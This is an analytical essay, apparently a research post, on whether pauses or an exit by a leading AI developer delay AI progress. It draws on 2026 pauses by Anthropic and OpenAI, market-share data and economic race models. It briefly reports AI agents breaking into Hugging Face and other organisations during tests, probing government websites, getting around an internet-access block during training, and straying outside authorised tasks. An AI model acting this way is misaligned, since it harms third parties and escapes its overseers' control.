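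Even on Amodei's account, only public access was delayed. Anthropic had the model from February, and an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. Someone who fears that criminals will misuse such a model might count most of the four months as a useful delay, but someone worried about AI speeding up AI research would count much less of that time, because Anthropic itself could still use Mythos.

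Anthropic's sales did not visibly suffer. Ramp, a payments company, tracks spending by more than 50,000 US businesses. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) reports that the share of these businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April to 34.4 percent, while OpenAI's share fell to 32.3 percent, putting Anthropic ahead for the first time. The article attributes the rise mainly to Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic kept selling. Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology, and its index counts paying companies rather than how much they use.

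Data from Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, are consistent with this. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Anthropic received at least 61 percent of spending through Vercel in every month from December 2025 to August 2026. That period includes all the months in which Anthropic withheld Mythos.

Customers who stop using one model can also switch to another from the same developer. Claude Fable 5 was off the market for a time and returned in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Its share of spending through Vercel then fell from 13.2 percent in July to 4.9 percent in August, as users moved to cheaper models. More of them switched to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to any other model. If Anthropic left the market, its customers could not switch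 to another of its models.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

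OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pause delayed it, because they don't know the original release date. Customers adopted it quickly. In its first 12 days on Vercel, Astra accounted for 7.7 percent of all spending, about twice as much as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier at the same price.

Anthropic had slowed down that summer too. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Because the same problem affected several developers at once, an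 industry-wide slowdown that summer would not show how rivals respond when one company pauses alone.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions less flattering explanations for the slowdown. The companies may have wanted to control their spending before going public, or they may have run out of compute. If compute was short, they would have had to slow down anyway, so the pauses removed less output than they appeared to.

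A longer stop followed in September. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during a training run, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

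OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had already built the model, so shelving it delayed public access to its capabilities, as with Mythos.

OpenAI's other business continued. By late October, OpenRouter, a service similar to Vercel's, listed two other OpenAI models from the 6.1 series, Terra and Sol Pro. In the week beginning 19 October, OpenAI's models received 7 percent more requests on OpenRouter than in the previous week.

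Rivals also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google had launched four models in its Gemini 4 family by 18 November. Both companies may have planned these releases long before OpenAI stopped, so the dates alone do not show that either company was responding to OpenAI's absence.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay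 if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Besides stopping pretraining, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. That is only about 2 percent of its staff, but it includes some senior technical leaders, so work on new capabilities could slow by more than the change in dates suggests.

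But smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said it would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. If it makes up two weeks, for example, a six-week delay in pretraining would delay the finished model by four weeks.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. That advantage may be growing. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress probably came from the company's own use of AI.

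Investors did not seem to see the delay as expensive. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

### Did Google gain because Anthropic slowed down?

Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, a model for programming and agents, on 18 November. On 29 November, OpenRouter's users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Google took 51.5 percent of the two companies' combined sales that day, up from between 20 and 30 percent for much of October, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). The 51.5 percent covers only one day and excludes spending on other developers' models.

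The pretraining delay is an unlikely cause. A model that had started pretraining in November would hardly have been on sale that month, so the delay didn't change which Anthropic products customers could buy. Amodei's announcement also came a day after Google overtook Anthropic. The models Anthropic had finished but not released are a more plausible cause, since some customers might have bought those instead of Neon.

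A good product at a low price could explain the whole shift, even if there had been no pause. Neon costs 25 percent less than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). Zonebourse also cites an estimate that weekly revenue growth at Antigravity, Google's programming tool, rose from about 6 percent to 21 percent after Neon's launch.

Google's higher share does not prove that Anthropic lost sales. Suppose OpenRouter's users were spending $75 a day on Anthropic's models and $25 on Google's. If spending on Google's models rose to $80 and spending on Anthropic's stayed the same, Google's share would rise from 25 percent to just under 52 percent.

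OpenRouter's public rankings cannot settle the question, because they count requests and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) rather than spending. For example, Anthropic received only 5.5 percent of requests in the week beginning 19 October, when it was still earning far more than Google on the platform. In the week to 2 December, Claude Opus 5.5 still processed more tokens than Neon.

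OpenRouter is also not typical of the market. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what large companies spend on API access to AI models, compared with 9 percent for Google.

### Can outsiders verify a pause?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

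There is some reason to believe Anthropic did change its plans. In its October share prospectus, the company had already told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. Another commenter argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Neither argument is evidence of how long the delay really was.

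Anthropic had already written in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Anthropic also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges whether the conditions have been met. It was writing about a pause by all developers, but its own delay would not meet this standard, because Anthropic is the only judge.

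The closest thing to a reply is Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the evaluators have begun work, and he wants the law to require them at all frontier developers. Evaluators who saw the training plans and computer records could check whether a run had moved, but they would also need permission to publish their findings. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, and according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

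Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step. He called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

### What would a real estimate require?

How long a pause delays a new capability depends on the nearest rival as well as the company that pauses. Suppose Anthropic would have released a new capability in week 0 but delays it until week 4.

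| When the nearest rival releases the same capability | First release | Delay for the public |
|---|---|---|
| One week before week 0 | the rival's | none |
| Week 2 | the rival's | 2 weeks |
| Week 8 | Anthropic's, in week 4 | 4 weeks |
| Week 3, though it had planned week 8 | the rival's | 3 weeks |
| Week 8, though it had planned week 2 | Anthropic's, in week 4 | 4 weeks |

The last row could apply if the rival also pauses. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic that autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay may have only slightly weakened its position relative to OpenAI, but the two pauses together could have delayed new capabilities more than either would have alone.

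To find the right row, researchers would need Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision, the date pretraining actually began, and rivals' release plans from before they learned of the delay. Rivals' actual release dates would not be enough, because a rival that released in week 8 may have planned that date all along or been delayed from week 2.

Records of compute use would show the effect of the pause, which depends on what Anthropic did with the chips it had reserved for pretraining. If it left them idle, the industry trained less. If it used them for smaller experiments, it could recover some of the lost time, and if it used them to serve customers, its sales could rise during the pause. Data on how much individual customers spent with each developer before and after would also help, since market shares alone do not show whether Google's new sales came from Anthropic's customers.

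## Would a leading AI developer's exit slow its rivals or speed them up?

Nobody outside the companies has the records to measure how rivals respond when a leading AI developer exits, but simple models show what the response would depend on. Suppose the runner-up works independently and is always three months behind. If the leader exits, every new capability arrives three months later than it would have.

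Progress may depend more on luck than this. If four developers each have a 25 percent yearly rate of making a certain breakthrough, their combined rate is 100 percent and the expected wait is one year. With three developers it is 16 months. The formula is

expected wait = 1 / (n × h)

where n is the number of developers and h is the yearly rate of each. In this model it makes no difference which developer leaves. Doraszelski (2003) describes such races as memoryless, because a firm's past research has no bearing on its current efforts, so nobody can be ahead. AI development is probably somewhere in between. OpenAI has led for months at a time, but several developers could make the next breakthrough.

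Both calculations assume that the remaining developers carry on exactly as before.

### Do rivals spend more or less after an exit?

Two classic models of research races give opposite answers. In both, the first firm to succeed wins the whole prize, and a firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) assumes that each firm pays for all its research at the start. If a rival leaves, the other firms spend more, because what they spend is more likely to win them the prize.

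Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), a reply to Loury, instead assumes that firms keep spending until one of them wins. In this model, if a rival leaves, the others spend less. With fewer rivals, a firm that has not won yet still has a good chance of winning later, so it gains less by hurrying.

Leaving out any fixed entry fee, a firm's expected profit is

Loury: V × h / (a + h + r) − x

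Lee and Wilde: (V × h − x) / (a + h + r)

Here V is the value of the prize, h is the firm's own yearly rate of success, a is its rivals' combined rate, and r is the interest rate. The firm's spending, x, is a single payment in Loury's model and a yearly one in Lee and Wilde's.

The table applies both formulas to a hypothetical race with an interest rate of 10 percent, in which a developer must spend four times as much to double its rate of success. Before the exit, the expected wait for a success is 12 months.

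| Developers | Wait if spending stays the same | Wait in Loury's model | Wait in Lee and Wilde's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four become three | 16 months | 14.7 months | 16.8 months |
| Two become one | 24 months | 29.9 months | 41.5 months |

When an exit leaves three developers, they spend more in Loury's model, which removes about a third of the delay the exit causes. In Lee and Wilde's model they spend less, which adds about a fifth to the delay. An exit never makes the breakthrough come sooner in either model. If only one developer remains, it spends less in both models because nobody can beat it to the prize.

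AI developers' costs partly fit both models. Developers have committed to much of their compute years ahead and cannot cancel most of those contracts, as in Loury's model. But they can decide each month how much of that compute to use for research, and they also buy some at short notice, as in Lee and Wilde's. Lee and Wilde's assumption therefore seems to fit the first months after an exit better, and Loury's fits decisions about new data centres. Neither model allows for developers that come second and still earn billions, as several do.

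The size of the prize may matter more than when firms pay. Delbono and Denicolò (1988), in *Incentives to Innovate in a Cournot Oligopoly*, let the prize depend on the number of firms in the market and found that more rivalry could then raise or lower each firm's spending. In the four-developer race, if the leaver's customers go to the other three and each one's prize grows by a third, the wait is about 12.7 months in both models, less than a month longer than before the exit. In practice, the customers' move would take time because chips are scarce.

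An exit could also bring a discouraged rival back into the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* examines races in which past research does count. In these races, a follower gives up unless it can jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. SpaceX, for example, rents much of its compute to Anthropic, but it might use more of that compute for its own Grok models if a leader dropped out.

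### How far do followers depend on the leader?

A rival may keep up with a leading AI developer through its own research or by learning from the leader's. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) explains that more research by the leader makes a follower's research less productive where firms can protect their discoveries, but more productive where knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs. The leader's exit should therefore speed followers up if it kept its secrets well, and slow them down if it did not.

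The next table again uses the runner-up that is three months behind. It shows how late each capability arrives if the runner-up works independently, if its pace halves once it has nothing left to copy, or if it becomes 20 percent faster by taking over the leader's chips and staff.

| When the leader would have reached the capability | Independent | Half as fast after catching up | 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
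| On the day it left | 3 months late | 3 months late | 2.5 months late |
| A year later | 3 months late | 15 months late | 0.5 months late |
| Two years later | 3 months late | 27 months late | 1.5 months early |

An exit could therefore speed up AI in the long run, but only if the rival gains a lot from it. The four other large US developers would have 24 percent more compute if they took over all of Anthropic's. If compute affects speed the way spending does in the race above, they would be about 11 percent faster, and the runner-up would need more than two years to make up the three months.

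DeepSeek's quick progress and Anthropic's complaints about distillation suggest that followers learn from leaders, but the reverse also happens. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI on its own, notes that US developers have adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered.

*America First* argues that if Chinese progress depends on public US models, slowing those models might slow both countries without a treaty. It calls this speculation and suggests testing it by measuring what share of each foreign model's capabilities comes from US models. That share would be hard to estimate from test scores alone, because a developer that copied a method could get the same scores as one that discovered it independently.

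Even a high proportion would not mean that one company's exit slowed its followers much. A developer needs only one good model to learn from, and if Anthropic left, OpenAI's and Google's models would still be available. Copying therefore matters more if a developer far ahead of everyone else exits, or if several leaders stop at once. Followers could also keep learning from the last models released before the exit, so they would not slow down immediately.

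A leader also speeds up its rivals by drawing investment into the field. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", though he believes Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. If Anthropic left, it would stop contributing to the race, but investors would still see other developers earning tens of billions of dollars.

### Anthropic's case against stopping alone

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that design their successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation. If less cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

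In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader case for staying (Amodei, 2026). He argues that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He also believes that a careful company can improve the rest of the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

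Rivals' behaviour gives this some support. After Anthropic promised in September to admit independent evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). But a company gives up much less by proposing limits than by delaying a model, and OpenAI had its own reasons to be cautious after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

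Anthropic's argument also requires the new leader to be less careful than Anthropic, which is hard to show. Both companies' models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026.

The race to the top also doesn't require Anthropic to be first. Amodei says it still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and that the company could set an example from second place. Slowing down enough to fall behind would preserve some of Anthropic's influence, put less pressure on rivals, and be easier to reverse than an exit.

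### Would rivals stop if they could be sure that others had?

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. If the comparison is right, one developer's exit would not persuade another to stop.

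*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of companies that share a risk of disaster, gives a different answer when that risk is high compared with profits. Each company would then prefer to stop if its rivals stopped, but not otherwise. Hypothetical payoffs for one of two developers show the difference:

| | Both stop | Only its rival stops | Neither stops | It stops alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
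| High shared risk | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival has stopped gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If the shared risk is high, it does better by also stopping. Anthropic's statement that it would probably pause if others did fits the bottom row, although a promise that depends on everyone else is easy to make.

*Racing to Ruin* finds that companies that cannot monitor each other well end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that its rivals will stop first. An exit would be more convincing than a pause, because a company that has closed and given up its computers cannot train in secret. But if several developers remained, each would still need to know that the others were stopping.

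AI developers might also be unable to agree legally on a joint pause. Felstead explains that US courts could treat one as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which is normally illegal whatever its purpose. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed. In a 1978 case about engineers, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for limiting competition. A company can lawfully stop alone, and others can independently follow, but a binding joint pause would be much safer legally if Congress required it.

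### Would a shutdown move governments?

Supporters of a shutdown argue that Anthropic's comparison leaves out the main effect of a shutdown. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments would find it hard to dismiss the danger as hype. Other developers say that competition forces them to continue, and the closure would show them that a company can choose to stop. Some writers prefer a public pause of a few months, verified by outsiders and open to rivals, because the company could resume if nobody joined.

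Their case can hold even if success is unlikely. Suppose a shutdown alone would delay a dangerous capability by three months, but also had a 5 percent chance of leading to an agreement that delayed it by five years. The expected delay would be almost six months, about half of it from the possible agreement. However, the 5 percent must be how much the shutdown raises the chance of an agreement compared with the company staying open. A leading developer can also lobby for an agreement, and its influence might disappear soon after it closed.

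Past appeals have had mixed results. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, according to Felstead. Signing a letter takes little sacrifice, so this does not show how people would respond to a shutdown that took a great deal. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 had more effect. Axios reports that it pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But officials may have been responding to the model's ability to find security flaws, not to Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

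Governments' response to the September call for a slowdown was less encouraging. Alberto reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The White House later set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei says the White House's accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to admitting independent evaluators. These measures followed the Hugging Face break-in as well as the appeals, so it is unclear how much the appeals contributed.

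Outsiders might also misread a shutdown. Some would take the developer's stated reason as an excuse for heavy losses, or see the closure as a sign that investors had overvalued AI, especially if the developer was a smaller one. Hospira's and 3M's public explanations seem to have persuaded few rivals, but an AI developer that said it was closing because of the risk of human extinction would send a much stronger message than either company did.

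### Pausing to open negotiations

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants a pause to lead to an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, US development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. The plan is mainly for a country rather than for one company.

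Lifland argues that making advanced AI safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, which Epoch AI puts at about seven months on average. If US developers paused without an agreement and Chinese developers kept their current pace, the Chinese developers would match the best public US models after about seven months. They would then slow down if they depended heavily on US models, so it would take them longer to get far ahead.

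The group's estimates also show how much depends on what a developer stops doing:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by six weeks but continues other research | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Developers wait 14 days before using each new model in AI research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
| Developers wait 60 to 90 days | about 2 months for full automation of AI research |

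Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. All the figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the waiting periods have these effects only if developers apply them throughout the period of rapid AI progress. An exit would stop all of the company's research, so it should delay new capabilities more than postponing one training run would.

So far there is little evidence that a pause would persuade China to join an agreement. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve US dominance. But Amodei also wanted to keep US export controls on chips, so China might respond differently if the United States slowed down first and offered something in return. The proposed pause would test this, but the United States would lose some of its lead.

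### Could output fall while risk rises?

An exit can reduce total output and still make AI more dangerous if the replacement output is riskier. Suppose a leader produces 40 of 100 units at a risk of 1 per unit, and its rivals produce the other 60 at a risk of 3 per unit.

| | Total output | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exit | 100 | 220 |
| After, with R = 0.25 | 70 | 210 |
| After, with R = 0.5 | 80 | 240 |

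With a replacement rate of 0.5, output falls by 20 percent but risk rises by 9 percent. The exit reduces risk only if

R < leaver's risk per unit / replacement's risk per unit

which here means an R below one third. If rivals are equally careful, any R below 1 reduces risk. Anthropic's case against leaving is therefore stronger if it is much more careful than its rivals and they can replace most of its output.

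This calculation suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud. For the disasters that most worry these companies, risk may depend more on how capable the best model is than on how much people use AI. *Racing to Ruin* treats disaster this way, so the risk depends on how far companies advance before they stop. In that case, a trailing developer's exit removes little risk, and the leader's exit delays the danger by the runner-up's lag, or by more or less if the runner-up's pace changes.

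Rivals may also become more or less careful after an exit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people compete in a game of at least five rounds, in which unsafe choices raised their own risk of a setback. Unsafe play depended partly on participants' willingness to take risks, but also on fear of falling behind, the opponent's moves and habits formed in early rounds. A runner-up that had been struggling to catch up might therefore become more careful after the leader's exit, but developers further back would still be behind. In the game, players bore the risks they took, whereas an AI developer imposes much of its risk on other people.

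The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on making AI safe could greatly reduce the danger, but one company's exit would probably provide a much shorter delay. An exit could even reduce the total amount of safety research. Suppose developers together complete 10 units of it a month, 4 at the leader, and a dangerous capability is 24 months away. If the leader closes and this delays the capability by three months, its rivals complete 162 units before it arrives, compared with the 240 that all the developers would have completed if the leader had stayed.

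If the leader instead stopped building more capable models but kept its safety researchers, the total would be 270. Amodei objects that safety researchers need capable models to study, so he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. But he now describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which suggests that the researchers would have plenty to study for some time. They would eventually need access to rivals' newer models, and would have to pay for their work without revenue from new models of their own.
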